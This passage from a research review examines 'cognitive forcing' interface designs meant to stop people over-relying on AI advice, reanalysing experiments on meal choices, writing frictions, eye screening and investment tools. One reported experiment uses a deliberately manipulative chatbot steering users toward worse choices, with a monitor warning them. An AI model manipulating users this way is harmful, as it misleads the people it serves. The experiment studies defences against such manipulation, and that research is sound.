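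The experiment had five groups of 30 people. One group had no help. Two read a briefing on the tactics beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example of a manipulative message. In the last two groups, the dog gave a warning and a question to reflect on during the conversation. One of these groups could dismiss the warning, while the other had to type a reply before going on. The researchers had predicted that the required reply would protect people best.

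| Group | Followed the AI's steer | Corrected p, compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | – |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 0.073 |
| Briefing and written example | 59.3% | 0.073 |
| Warning | 53.7% | 0.004 |
| Warning and required reply | 63.0% | 0.147 |

Only the dismissible warning significantly reduced compliance. In the hotel example, 13 per cent of people who saw it chose the worse hotel, compared with 50 per cent of people with no help. Adding a required reply gave no detectable benefit. Results were worse with it, but not significantly (p = 0.194).

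With 30 people in each group, this result doesn't show that the reply did harm. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the reply's effect on compliance, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from a decrease of one percentage point to an increase of about 20. The reply may have made no difference or undone much of the warning's effect, but it is unlikely to have had a large benefit.

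The number of interruptions may explain why. Going by the published error rates, the monitor gave about 13 warnings per person, nearly four of them at turns where the script had no manipulation. People in the reply group had to stop and type something each time, though a single letter was enough. Someone who has just answered several pointless questions may hurry through the next one to get back to the conversation.

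The warnings changed participants' choices but did not lead them to flag more manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80 per cent never flagged a manipulative one. They may have resisted the manipulation without recognising it, or they may have seen little point in flagging a message that a warning had already marked.

Compliance in this experiment is not quite the same as overreliance. In eight of the ten manipulative turns, participants either accepted or declined a suggestion, and a suggestion can be sensible even if it comes with flattery. A warning could also make people decline more suggestions of every kind. Comparing choices in the neutral turns across the groups would show whether the warning made people more selective or just more suspicious of suggestions in general.

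### How far the results from single decisions carry over

No experiment with text, plans or conversations has clearly reproduced the fall in overreliance that forcing produced in the meal experiment. The assumptions exercise is the best candidate, but whether it beat the ordinary interface depends on a regression that may be coded backwards. Most of the groups were too small to reliably detect a moderate benefit, so the evidence is weak both for and against one.

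The effect of timing on how much people take from the AI carries over better to writing. Writers copied about 20 percentage points less of the finished text when they could not get it immediately, just as people in the meal experiment followed the AI's advice less often when it was delayed. But copying less improves the result only if the writers' own text is better than the AI text it replaces, and a capable AI will often write better than they do.

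Forcing is likely to be less effective with long texts. In the meal experiment, the extra step made people think about the choice that the AI had got wrong, but someone who stops to think about a six-step plan or a 500-word draft may think carefully about the wrong part. A step that directs people to the right part should help more than one that only demands effort, and the results tend to support this. The assumptions exercise, which asked about particular steps, did better than a general what-if question, and a warning about a particular message worked without requiring a reply.

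Directing users to a problem requires some idea of where it is. The dog could do this because it checked for five known tactics, and the assumptions exercise may have done it because one of its options described the planted error. Neither method would necessarily find a false figure in an otherwise good report. If a tool can find such figures reliably, correcting them may be simpler than making the user think about them.

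Errors were also common in the experiments. Three of the five plans were faulty, and the chatbot was manipulative in more than a third of its turns. Current models make far fewer obvious mistakes than the one that wrote the staff-policy answers, so users may have to answer dozens of questions about sound drafts before one helps them find an error.

A better test would plant a single false claim in a long draft and randomly assign people to an ordinary interface, a delay, a question about the faulty passage, or the same kind of question about a sound passage. The main outcome would be whether the false claim remained in the text they submitted. Comparing the two question groups would show how much it helps to direct people to the right passage, and comparing the delay with the ordinary interface would show how much extra time alone helps.

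## What users say about effort, trust and liking

A forcing step can only help people who are willing to use a tool that contains one. Summaries of the meal experiment often say that users disliked the forcing designs, and Buçinca and colleagues state in their abstract that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. But "disliked" can mean several things, and the evidence is different for each. A design can take longer without feeling harder, and people can lose some trust in an AI and still want to use it.

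### Ratings in the meal experiment

After each block of 13 questions, participants rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The system was complex." | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I found this task difficult." | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently." | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
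| "I trust this AI's suggestions for optimal replacement." | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |

Participants' ratings of forcing and immediate advice differed significantly only on complexity. They did not rate the task as significantly harder with forcing, despite the extra steps. Trust was 0.19 points lower with forcing. The 95 per cent confidence interval, estimated from the published test statistic, runs from a fall of about 0.4 points to almost no change, so a moderate loss of trust is possible. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another on any rating.

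Participants also liked forcing significantly better than having no AI. Compared with no AI, immediate advice raised their wish to use the system by 0.65 points and forcing raised it by 0.49, about three quarters as much.

Even the complexity rating is hard to interpret, because it was highest with no AI, the condition with the simplest interface. Participants apparently counted the difficulty of the problem as part of the system's complexity. Forcing leaves people to work on the problem without advice for a while, which may be why they rated it as more complex than immediate advice.

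### Why the correlations are weak evidence about the designs

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people did best in the conditions they trusted and preferred least. The evidence for this trade-off is mainly correlations between ratings and performance. On the plates that the AI misread, people who trusted the AI more, or wanted to use it more often, did worse. People who found the task more difficult were more likely to remove the right ingredient.

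The same correlations would appear if there were only one design. Suppose 100 people all get immediate advice. Half of them trust the AI, rate their trust in it 5 and follow eight of its ten wrong suggestions. The other half are wary, rate their trust 2 and follow three. Trust and performance are strongly negatively correlated, although everyone used the same interface. The correlation would remain if the researchers added a forcing design that people trusted just as much, because it comes from differences between people. A person who trusts the AI will tend to follow its wrong suggestions under any interface.

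Cause and effect may also be reversed. Participants gave their ratings after answering the questions, so catching the AI's errors may have lowered their trust. Someone who noticed that the AI had mistaken rice for cauliflower, for example, had a good reason to trust it less.

Another correlation suggests that some participants were careless. People who wanted to use the system frequently were worse at finding the right ingredient when the AI was right, even though anyone who followed the AI should have done well on those plates. People who agreed that the task was difficult and the system complex also did worse on them. Participants who rushed through the questions and agreed with every statement would produce this pattern. But carelessness can't explain everything, because people who found the task difficult did better when the AI was wrong.

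The comparison of average ratings is better evidence, because chance decided which designs each person used. It shows a rise in perceived complexity and, at most, modest losses of trust and liking. (These averages also hide a difference between people who enjoy thinking and people who don't.)

### Workload and time

*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) shows the costs much more clearly. It tested six "frictions", deliberate obstacles that applied to every message. In a session of about an hour, 24 people each wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power and universal basic income. They wrote one with an ordinary chatbot, one without AI and one with each friction.

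Participants used five scales from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, to rate mental demand, physical demand, effort, frustration and how well they thought they did. They also rated their sense of ownership of the text on a five-point scale. The table shows average increases over the ordinary chatbot.

| Interface | Workload | Frustration | Minutes | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
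| Prompts need 20 words, and replies are half as long | +5.7 | +7.6 | +3.4 | +1.9 |
| Reply visible for 15 seconds at a time | +5.7 | +7.5 | +2.0 to 2.3 | +1.2 |
| Chatbot replies only with questions | +5.6 | +6.5 | +3.0 | +2.3 |
| One sentence per reply | +4.6 | +5.8 | +2.0 to 2.3 | +1.4 |
| Reply visible only while holding down four keys | +4.6 | +5.7 | +2.0 to 2.3 | +1.0 |
| User drafts an answer before the chatbot replies | +2.1 | +2.3 | +2.0 to 2.3 | +1.0 |
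| No AI | +3.4 | +1.7 | +1.3 | +2.7 |

All six frictions significantly increased workload, time and users' sense of ownership. People took 3.2 minutes per paragraph with the ordinary chatbot, about 4.5 with no AI, and between 5 and 7 with the frictions. So every friction made writing slower than it was without AI, and all but one also made it more work. On longer tasks, where AI can save hours, a few extra minutes would matter less.

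Participants objected to some kinds of effort more than others. One thought the 20-word minimum produced better answers because most of the points were their own. Another complained of having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words". Participants were most critical of effort unrelated to the writing, such as getting back a reply that had vanished before they finished reading it. The questioning chatbot helped people who had not yet formed a view, but it frustrated one participant who already had an argument and wanted facts to support it.

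Drafting an answer first, a form of the judgment-first design, took the least work but did little for memory. Participants wrote, solved a set of arithmetic problems, and then tried to recall what they had written. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.38 with the ordinary chatbot, about 0.45 when they had drafted first, 0.78 with the questioning chatbot and 0.88 with no AI. The gain from drafting first was not significant. Chen and Gero suggest this is because the chatbot could still write the rest once people had contributed an idea.

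Most participants said their sense of ownership depended on how much of the work they had done themselves, and it was highest when they had no AI. A greater sense of ownership is therefore not evidence that people liked an interface. Asked about the chatbot replies that disappeared after 15 seconds, one participant said "I just wrote it myself". That would raise ownership even if the participant disliked the chatbot.

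Lighter steps may not feel like extra work. When Ghosh and colleagues had people answer questions about an AI's plan, overall workload did not differ significantly among the four groups (p = 0.39). Their questionnaire was sensitive enough to detect differences between the writing tasks. People who did both the assumptions and what-if exercises rated the questions themselves as slightly more demanding than people who did only the assumptions exercise.

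Two differences between the studies probably help explain the contrast. Ghosh and colleagues' questions appeared once per task, while Chen and Gero's frictions interrupted every exchange. Ghosh and colleagues' participants also each tried only one version, so they could not compare it with an easier one. Chen and Gero's participants used eight interfaces in an hour, which makes any extra effort obvious. Real users could make a similar comparison if a chatbot they already knew added a forcing step.

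### What the time means to a busy doctor

A few minutes matter more to someone who makes the same decision all day. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with eye doctors at a Danish hospital who screen diabetes patients for retinal damage. The hospital's AI marks small bleeds and bulging blood vessels, and labels each image green, yellow or red. When all of a patient's images were green, the doctors who relied on the labels cut their inspection from about 15 seconds per image to about 5, which saves about 100 seconds per patient at ten images each.

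Bach and colleagues then walked six doctors through a prototype with three steps meant to reduce bias. The doctor assessed the images before seeing the AI's labels, wrote down the reasons for any abnormality she reported, and saw the AI's marks if it had found something she had missed. Three of the doctors expected the steps to improve diagnosis but slow them down. The other three did not think their diagnoses could get more accurate.

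Two doctors pointed out that hiding the labels would make them examine every image from scratch, which is the purpose of a judgment-first design. A quick look at a green-labelled image is risky because the AI looks for only two signs of disease, and one doctor remembered it giving a green label to an image with a large tumour. But most of the time nothing is wrong, and the hospital introduced the AI to save time. Doctors who already ignored the labels didn't mind losing them. Hiding the labels can therefore be a serious nuisance to people who rely on the AI, even though they need this step more than people who don't.

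The doctors saw more value in a warning about something they had missed, since people get tired when they screen for hours. But most remarked that the program would now be checking them instead of the other way around. One who distrusted the AI compared this to a janitor lecturing an executive, and said he would accept correction from a more capable system. The doctors were giving opinions on a demonstration and had not used the prototype with patients.

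### Trust, confidence and satisfaction

Spending more time does not always make people less satisfied. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) describes a study in which 21 people, nearly all with experience investing in funds, managed an imaginary portfolio using two AI assistants in random order. One recommended funds to buy and sell. The other, called ExtendAI, made them write out their own plan and reasons first, then pointed out risks and gaps in the plan.

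| | Own plan first | Direct recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Trusted the assistant | 76% | 71% |
| Found it helpful | 81% | 71% |
| Gained new insights | 52% | 67% |
| Felt confident in the decision | 67% | 86% |
| Were satisfied after seeing the outcome | 67% | 43% |

Writing a plan doubled the time people took, but they trusted ExtendAI about as much and were more often satisfied with the outcome. The study had only 21 participants, and the difference was one person for trust and five for satisfaction. It reports no significance tests, so these figures are at most suggestive.

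The difference in satisfaction may have come partly from how people assign blame. According to a companion paper, *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), people who got direct recommendations tended to blame the AI for disappointing results, while those who started from their own plan seemed to feel the decision was theirs. People may judge their own mistakes more kindly than an assistant's, which would make satisfaction a poor guide to the quality of the advice.

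However, fewer people were confident after writing a plan. This is not necessarily a fault, because people who have to give reasons may discover that some of them are weak. A direct recommendation can make people feel sure without good reason, as it did in the film-question experiments.

A lower average trust rating also can't show whether people came to trust a good AI too little or stopped overtrusting it, because the rating doesn't account for how reliable the AI was. Helpfulness ratings are just as hard to interpret. Bach and colleagues note that in Fogliato and colleagues' study, veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output found it less helpful than those who saw it at once. This may only reflect that radiologists have less use for help once they have finished their reports.

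### Whether people can tell what helps them

Ratings of helpfulness are a limited guide to what improves people's decisions. Ghosh and colleagues write in their abstract that people found the what-if exercise more helpful than the assumptions exercise, although it was worse at reducing overreliance. In their detailed results, however, the two exercises did not differ significantly in rated helpfulness. People rated the combination as significantly more helpful than either exercise alone, but those who did both were not significantly less overreliant than any other group.

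In the separate interviews, 12 people tried the two exercises and the version with no questions. Six preferred the assumptions exercise, four the what-if exercise and one the version with no questions. One participant said the what-if exercise was "more mental work than I expected". Nobody thought the version without questions supported critical thinking. Yet in the main experiment, where people rated only the version they had used, the groups did not differ significantly in how much critical thinking they reported. People may value a question when they can compare it with a plain "proceed" button, but otherwise hardly notice that it is missing.

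Buçinca and colleagues expected a conflict between performance and preference partly because of research on teaching. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) compared two ways of teaching physics to 149 Harvard students. In the passive version, an instructor explained how to solve a set of problems. In the active version, students tried the problems in small groups before the instructor gave them the same solutions. Every student had one class of each kind, on different topics, followed by a survey and a test.

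Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after active classes than after lectures, but rated how much they had learned 0.56 standard deviations lower. Of the 17 students interviewed, 15 found the active classes disjointed and 16 found the lectures more enjoyable and easier to follow. Deslauriers and colleagues think students mistook the smoothness of a lecture for learning and their own struggle in active classes for a lack of it. Beginners are especially likely to make this mistake because they don't know enough to judge their own progress.

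If users of forcing designs make the same mistake as the physics students, designers should give less weight to their complaints. But the students learned more from the active classes, whereas people in the meal experiment made no better decisions overall with forcing than with immediate advice. Users who feel that an extra step is not improving their work may therefore be right. To show that they are mistaken, researchers would need a forcing design that clearly improves results but that people still rate as unhelpful.

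Other evidence on teaching is mixed. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a survey in which 67.5 per cent of students in classes with a lot of group work felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 per cent in classes with little. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* reports a randomised trial in which medical students instead felt they learned more from active sessions. They already had degrees and may have been better judges of their own learning. Effort can also make a method seem better, which may be why Ghosh and colleagues' participants rated the version with the most questions highest.

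### Adoption and long-term use

Buçinca and colleagues predict that fewer people will adopt systems with forcing designs, because users will resist them. They did not measure adoption. Their closest evidence is participants' ratings, after about seven minutes with the system, of how much they agreed that they would like to use it frequently. The other studies of forcing in this section also lasted a single session, or an interview in the case of the eye doctors. People's stated willingness to use a system is weak evidence that they will still be using it in six months.

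When Ghosh and colleagues asked their 12 interviewees what they would want in everyday tools, five chose the assumptions exercise, three chose the what-if exercise and two wanted both available. The other two preferred no questions, although one of them had earlier praised the assumptions exercise for structuring the evaluation. Many of Chen and Gero's participants said in interviews that they wanted to be able to turn a friction on and off. One thought that a chatbot that asks questions would be useful for studying but should be optional for writing.

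ChatGPT already offers such a choice. In July 2025 OpenAI added a study mode, which takes users through a problem in steps instead of just giving the answer. Chen and Gero take this as a sign of interest in frictions that users can switch on themselves. But the mode's existence doesn't show how many people use it or how long they leave it on. Those who switch it on are also likely to be people who already want to think for themselves.

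Doctors at the Danish hospital could choose how much to use an AI that had no forcing steps. It had been available since 2018, and four of the seven doctors whom Bach and colleagues first interviewed used it regularly. The other three found it too limited. Several doctors said they would accept the bias-reducing steps more readily if the AI made fewer mistakes and recognised more diseases. This is a problem for designers because a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors for the steps to catch.

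People can quickly find ways around a forcing step. Within their first few minutes with the 20-word minimum, one of Chen and Gero's participants padded prompts with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in text that the chatbot had written earlier. The software was supposed to block some kinds of repetition. With months of practice, users would probably find easier tricks, and they might start entering a stock phrase when asked to type a reason.

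Attitudes can also improve with time. In a later physics course, Deslauriers and colleagues gave students a 20-minute talk on why active learning feels less effective than it is. By the end of the semester, more than 65 per cent said they felt significantly better about the effectiveness of active learning. The study had no comparison class without the talk, so some of this change may have come from getting used to the method or seeing good results. Users of an AI tool seldom get such clear feedback, because nobody tells them which of its suggestions were wrong.

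Friction has been studied for longer outside AI. Chen and Gero cite research on phones and social media in which short delays and reminders reduced mindless use but also annoyed people. One study followed phone users over time in everyday life. But people who install such a delay usually want to use an app less, whereas someone who opens an AI tool at work wants to finish a task, so an employer who makes a delay compulsory can't expect workers to accept it as willingly.

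One eye doctor suggested using the steps only occasionally, to make people start thinking for themselves again and keep them from falling "asleep completely". Bach and colleagues recommend the same, partly because doctors would be less likely to feel constantly checked. They cite studies of techniques for reducing bias that found benefits over periods of up to eight weeks, but say evidence of lasting effects is scarce. Occasional steps would take less time and might become routine more slowly, but they wouldn't help users catch wrong advice given between them.

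Ratings from a first session could be too pessimistic or too optimistic, because people may stop minding a question once they are used to it, but they may also stop reading it. Researchers could tell these apart by following users for several months and recording how long they spend on the question, whether they switch it off, and how often they accept a planted wrong suggestion. If complaints and time spent both fell while people accepted more of the wrong suggestions, that would suggest they minded the question less because they had stopped thinking about it.

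## Whether people who enjoy thinking benefit most

An average improvement can hide large differences between users. Researchers call the result an intervention-generated inequality when an intervention mainly helps people who were already better off. Suppose a course on checking AI advice raises the share of errors caught from 60 to 80 per cent in one group and from 40 to 50 per cent in another. Both groups improve, but the gap between them grows from 20 to 30 percentage points.

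Buçinca and colleagues checked the meal experiment for an inequality of this kind. They treated people high in need for cognition as the advantaged group because earlier studies had consistently found that such people look for more information and think about it more deeply. People low in the trait more often rely on surface cues, such as whether a claim comes from an authority or a celebrity. Research on software also suggested that people high in the trait are more willing to choose methods that take more thought but save manual work. In one study of recommender systems, however, explanations raised confidence less among people high in the trait than among people low in it.

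Buçinca and colleagues concluded that cognitive forcing benefited people who enjoy thinking more than people who don't. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* repeats this conclusion for a general computing audience. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites it as one reason to treat need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys thinking, as a particularly relevant difference between users. The conclusion is plausible, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than these retellings suggest.

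### The 2021 results for each group

After their first block of questions, participants answered four items from the need for cognition questionnaire. The researchers had planned to compare participants by their scores, and split them at the median into a high group and a low group. With an AI's help, the high group removed the right ingredient 67 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the low group.

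The table covers the plates that the AI misread.

| | High group, immediate advice | High group, forcing | Low group, immediate advice | Low group, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the AI's ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Removed the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Removed another wrong ingredient | 16% | 15% | 38% | 39% |
| Both choices right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Followed the AI on both choices | 39% | 32% | 22% | 19% |

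On the first choice, forcing reduced overreliance by a statistically significant 20 points in the high group (p = 0.004) and by a non-significant 13 points in the low group. Both groups removed the right ingredient significantly more often with forcing, by 21 points in the high group and 17 in the low. Only the high group improved significantly on the stricter measure, which requires both choices to be right.

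Cognitive forcing helped people low in need for cognition, who found the right ingredient almost three times as often with it as without it.

### Whether the groups differed from each other

A significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not show that the effects differ, because each test compares only one group's change with zero. Two groups can change by nearly the same amount and still fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold, particularly when one group's results are noisier. Finding out whether forcing had a larger benefit for people who enjoy thinking requires comparing the two groups' changes directly.

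For overreliance on the first choice, the changes were 20 and 13 points, a gap of 7. The standard errors of the four averages were 5 points each in the high group and 6 each in the low group. Treating the averages as independent, the standard error of the gap is

√(5² + 5² + 6² + 6²) = √122 ≈ 11 points.

The gap is therefore well below one standard error. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 15 points in the low group's favour to about 29 points in the high group's. Some participants used both kinds of interface, so the averages are not fully independent. The published test statistics allow for this, and the standard error calculated from them is also about 11 points.

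The gap also depends on measuring the benefit in percentage points. Overreliance fell from 77 to 57 per cent in the high group and from 50 to 37 per cent in the low group, which is a proportional reduction of 26 per cent in both.

For finding the right ingredient, the gap between the improvements is 4 points, with a standard error of about 8.

The evidence that people who enjoy thinking benefit more is stronger on the measure that requires both choices to be right. The high group improved by 9 points and the low group by 3, and each of the four averages had a standard error of 2 points. The gap is therefore 6 points with a standard error of 4, which gives a 95 per cent interval from about −2 to 14 and a p-value of roughly 0.13. One of the paper's tables gives the low group's rate with forcing as 7 per cent instead of 6, which would shrink the gap to 5. Both groups seldom got both choices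 right on these plates, so the comparison is based on roughly 40 correct answers out of 663.

Even if this gap is real, it may not come from a difference in how well the groups detected AI errors. With forcing, the two groups noticed the right ingredient at similar rates, 29 and 26 per cent. Among those who did, about 38 per cent of the high group chose the best substitute, compared with about 23 per cent of the low group. After catching the mistake, the high group may have been better at choosing a substitute by flavour, or more willing to work on it.

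These results don't prove that the groups benefited equally. The interval reaches 29 points, so the experiment was too small to rule out a large difference.

### Which inequality forcing might widen

The high group can be called privileged in accuracy but not in overreliance. With immediate advice, its members followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 77 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent in the low group, a statistically significant difference. Even with forcing, the high group overrelied more than the low group did without it. If anything, forcing narrowed the gap, from 27 percentage points to 20.

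This baseline conflicts with a common summary of the research. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) describes people high in need for cognition as less likely to overrely, citing four studies. One of the four is about partial explanations, which De Jong and colleagues tested on shortest-path and text-correction tasks. The association may hold for those tasks but not in the meal experiment.

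But the low group was not better at spotting mistakes. With immediate advice, both groups found the right ingredient on fewer than one misread plate in ten. The low group overrelied less because its members often removed something that was neither the AI's choice nor the right one. The reconstruction used earlier for the whole sample can also estimate how often each group followed the AI's first choice when it was right:

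| | AI right (estimated) | AI wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High group, immediate advice | 85% | 77% | 8 points |
| High group, forcing | 81% | 57% | 24 points |
| Low group, immediate advice | 57% | 50% | 7 points |
| Low group, forcing | 50% | 37% | 13 points |

When advice appeared immediately, participants who enjoyed thinking less followed both good and bad advice less often than those who enjoyed it more, by about the same margin. This looks more like inattention or trouble with the task than healthy skepticism. Some may have just wanted to finish and collect the fee.

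The last column shows how selective people were. Forcing raised selectivity by 16 points in the high group and 6 in the low group, as one would expect if people who enjoy thinking made better use of the interruption. But the 10-point difference has a standard error of perhaps 15, so this too is only weak evidence.

Across all the plates, forcing did not significantly change either group's total accuracy. The high group's lead in finding the right ingredient was 21 points with immediate advice and 24 with forcing, a difference that could easily be noise.

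### Who lost trust and liking

The high group rated the system less favorably with forcing than with immediate advice. Its average trust in the AI fell from 3.89 to 3.56 on the five-point scale, and its wish to use the system frequently fell from 3.75 to 3.44. Both falls were significant, and the high group also rated forcing as significantly more complex. The low group's ratings did not change significantly. Its trust was 3.93 with either kind of interface, and its wish to use the system frequently rose slightly, from 3.73 to 3.86.

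As with overreliance, significant falls in one group don't establish a difference between groups. The two groups' changes in trust differ by 0.33 points, with a standard error of about 0.25. Their changes in liking differ by 0.44 points, which is between 1.7 and 2 standard errors from zero, depending on how the error is estimated. So the evidence that the groups differed in how they felt about forcing is somewhat better than the evidence that forcing reduced their overreliance by different amounts. But one borderline result is not surprising when several ratings are compared.

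People who like thinking might mind forcing less. In *Need for Cognition is associated with a preference for higher task load* (2023), participants did a memory exercise called the n-back, in which they said whether each item matched the one a set number of steps earlier. Those with higher need for cognition found the harder versions less effortful and less unpleasant than others did.

One possible explanation is that forcing steps don't feel like thinking. The wait condition, for example, gave people nothing to solve. Those who were happy to work on the problem may have resented not being able to choose when to see the advice. The low group found the task harder overall (3.10 on the difficulty scale, against 2.62) and may have welcomed the time.

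The low group's success at finding the right ingredient rose almost as much as the high group's, but its trust in the AI did not change. This is evidence against the idea that the high group's trust fell because they caught the AI's mistakes.

*Drag or Traction* (2026), a qualitative study of designers who used AI to generate ideas, suggests that the people who most need friction are the least likely to accept it. One participant pasted the AI's output unchanged when nothing stood in the way, then rejected the version with added friction outright. The paper relates this to reactance, the tendency to resist anything that threatens a freedom one values, in this case working efficiently. The meal experiment partly fits this idea, since the group that followed the AI most often also liked forcing less than immediate advice. But that group scored high in need for cognition, so the people who need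 friction may not be the ones who don't enjoy thinking.

### What the score captures

The standard need for cognition questionnaire, published in 1984, has 18 items. *Need for Cognition Scale* (Borchert, 2012) presents each with nine answer choices. Four items measure the trait less precisely than 18, so some people will be put in the wrong group, which tends to make real differences between the groups look smaller. Splitting at the median also discards information, because it groups someone just above the middle with the keenest thinker in the sample and separates them from someone just below. Both choices could have hidden a real effect of the trait.

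Participants also answered the items after one block of the task, so their scores may partly reflect the interface they had used. Someone who had just struggled with 13 meals might have been less inclined to agree that she enjoys hard problems.

Researchers also cannot assign people to enjoy thinking, so the high group may have known more about food, taken the job more seriously or been more able. *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence*, a meta-analysis, notes in its introduction that studies differ considerably on how closely the trait is related to intelligence. If the high group did gain more from forcing, any of these differences could be the reason.

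### Later tests of interventions

A simple equation helps in sorting the later evidence:

accuracy = *a* + *b* × forcing + *c* × trait + *d* × forcing × trait

Here forcing is 1 for people who get the extra step and 0 for everyone else, and the trait is a person's full questionnaire score. The coefficient *c* measures how much better people high in the trait do with the ordinary interface, and *d* measures how much more they gain from forcing. The claim about unequal benefit concerns *d*, but much of the research cited for it is about *c*.

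Vejandla and colleagues' experiment on mental health emergencies comes closest to repeating the 2021 analysis. It found that forcing failed particularly among people low in need for cognition. This is consistent with the claim, but it is odd support because the designs did not work overall. The difference between people high and low in need for cognition could come from chance or from harm to those low in it. The study's groups were also small, and splitting each in two by this trait would probably leave fewer than 50 people in each half.

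Ghosh and colleagues, who tested questions about an AI's plan, report that people's cognitive disposition (traits such as need for cognition and open-minded thinking) and familiarity with generative AI affected how likely they were to revise their first judgment of the AI's work. But overreliance depended mainly on which questions they got. This counts somewhat against the claim that people who enjoy thinking benefit most. Someone who revises more readily may correct a mistake or abandon a correct judgment, so a trait can make people more likely to revise their judgments without making forcing work better for them.

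*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) separates *c* from *d* most clearly. It tested whether metacognitive feedback, which is intended to make people monitor their own thinking, would stop them handing their work to a language model. People high in need for cognition took fewer answers from the assistant and did better without it, but the effect of the feedback did not depend significantly on this trait, on trust in AI or on confidence. Participants still varied widely in how much they took from the assistant, and stable differences between people accounted for 82 per cent of the variation that the statistical model left unexplained. Feedback is gentler than a compulsory forcing step, so the result may not carry over to forcing.

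Li and Fan's *Bias in Algorithm‐Assisted Decision‐Making* gives a stronger sign that the trait can matter. They offered people a financial incentive to find and correct biased predictions. Relative to an incentive for accuracy alone, this incentive reduced bias more among people high in need for cognition than among others in the second of their two experiments. The finding concerns *d*, though for a different intervention. An incentive gives people a reason to check but, unlike a forcing step, lets them choose how, which may suit people who like working things out.

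Psychologists have had trouble establishing a similar pattern for rewards in general. Sandra and Otto (2018), in *Cognitive capacity limitations and Need for Cognition differentially predict reward-induced cognitive effort*, linked need for cognition to how much extra mental effort people put in for a reward, but a 2025 replication with new data did not reproduce the main result. *Need for cognition does not account for individual differences in metacontrol* (2022) found that rewards led people to use more effortful decision strategies largely regardless of their need for cognition.

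*Offline Reinforcement Learning* cites earlier work in which people high in need for cognition also benefited more from explanations without recommendations, the design that taught people most about nutrition. This gives some support to the idea that people who enjoy thinking benefit most. The advice in Gajos and Mamykina's experiments was always right, so a larger benefit there would mean more learning or better answers rather than less overreliance.

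### The trait without any forcing

In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) tested whether people high in need for cognition have an advantage over people low in it in the first place. The 288 participants each decided on eight loan requests, either alone or with an AI that gave its prediction, confidence and general accuracy. In some conditions, the AI also gave one of four kinds of explanation. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or mental load. They also ranked the importance of the on-screen information alike, with facts about the loan first, then the explanation, then the AI's prediction and the figures about its reliability.

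Cau and Spano deliberately used no forcing, so their study can't show whether forcing widens the gap between people who enjoy thinking and those who enjoy it less. Their results do make the gap without forcing look less dependable. The group that enjoys thinking more was 23 points better at finding the right ingredient in the meal experiment, but had no detectable lead in the loan experiment. Cau and Spano suggest that differences linked to this trait may shrink as tasks become more complex. Another possibility is that enjoying thinking helps less when a person knows nothing about lending. Each person also made only eight decisions, which gives a crude measure of accuracy, so a small advantage could have gone unnoticed.

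Need for cognition may not predict who uses AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), it had no significant effect on whether people used AI for a task (p = 0.50), whereas people with a more favourable attitude to AI used it more often (p < 0.001). Designers trying to identify the people most likely to over-rely on AI might learn more by asking about their attitudes to AI than about how much they enjoy thinking.

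### Handing decisions to others

Besides how much they enjoy thinking, people differ in how they cope with the stress of making decisions. Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Passing the Buck to AI* with a questionnaire that distinguishes vigilance (gathering information carefully before choosing), hypervigilance (deciding in a rushed and anxious way) and buckpassing (leaving the decision to someone else). One buckpassing item is "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me."

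The 810 participants, who were volunteers on a research website, judged whether statements about food were facts or myths. They were asked to imagine that their answers would go into a pamphlet for a children's health organisation. For each statement, they could choose to see an answer ChatGPT had given beforehand, and its explanation. People who scored higher on buckpassing were more likely to look at ChatGPT's answers, spent less time on the explanations and reported relying on the AI more. People who scored higher on vigilance spent more time on the explanations.

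Everyone in the study had to ask for the advice, so the results are relevant to on-demand designs. Buckpassers opened the AI's answers most readily and read the explanations least, so an on-demand button may do little for the people who most need it. Judgment-first designs at least make them answer first, although they could enter anything and then copy the AI's answer.

Mei and colleagues infer that buckpassers are more susceptible to misinformation from AI, but time spent reading and self-reported reliance can't establish this. A person may read briefly because she already knows the answer, and deferring to a better-informed source is often sensible. The study also had no group that saw the advice automatically, so its results don't show how these people would have responded to a different interface. Unlike need for cognition, the patterns are ways of coping that can vary with the situation.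 The same doctor might be vigilant at the start of a shift and inclined to pass the buck at the end, and a questionnaire filled in once wouldn't capture that change.

### How far the claim holds up

People high in need for cognition appear to do better work with AI in some tasks, though not all. A step that only creates an opportunity to think may plausibly do more for people who take such opportunities. But the evidence that forcing benefits people high in need for cognition more comes mainly from one comparison in one experiment, and the direct test of that comparison is inconclusive on every measure of performance. Later studies of other interventions have had mixed results.

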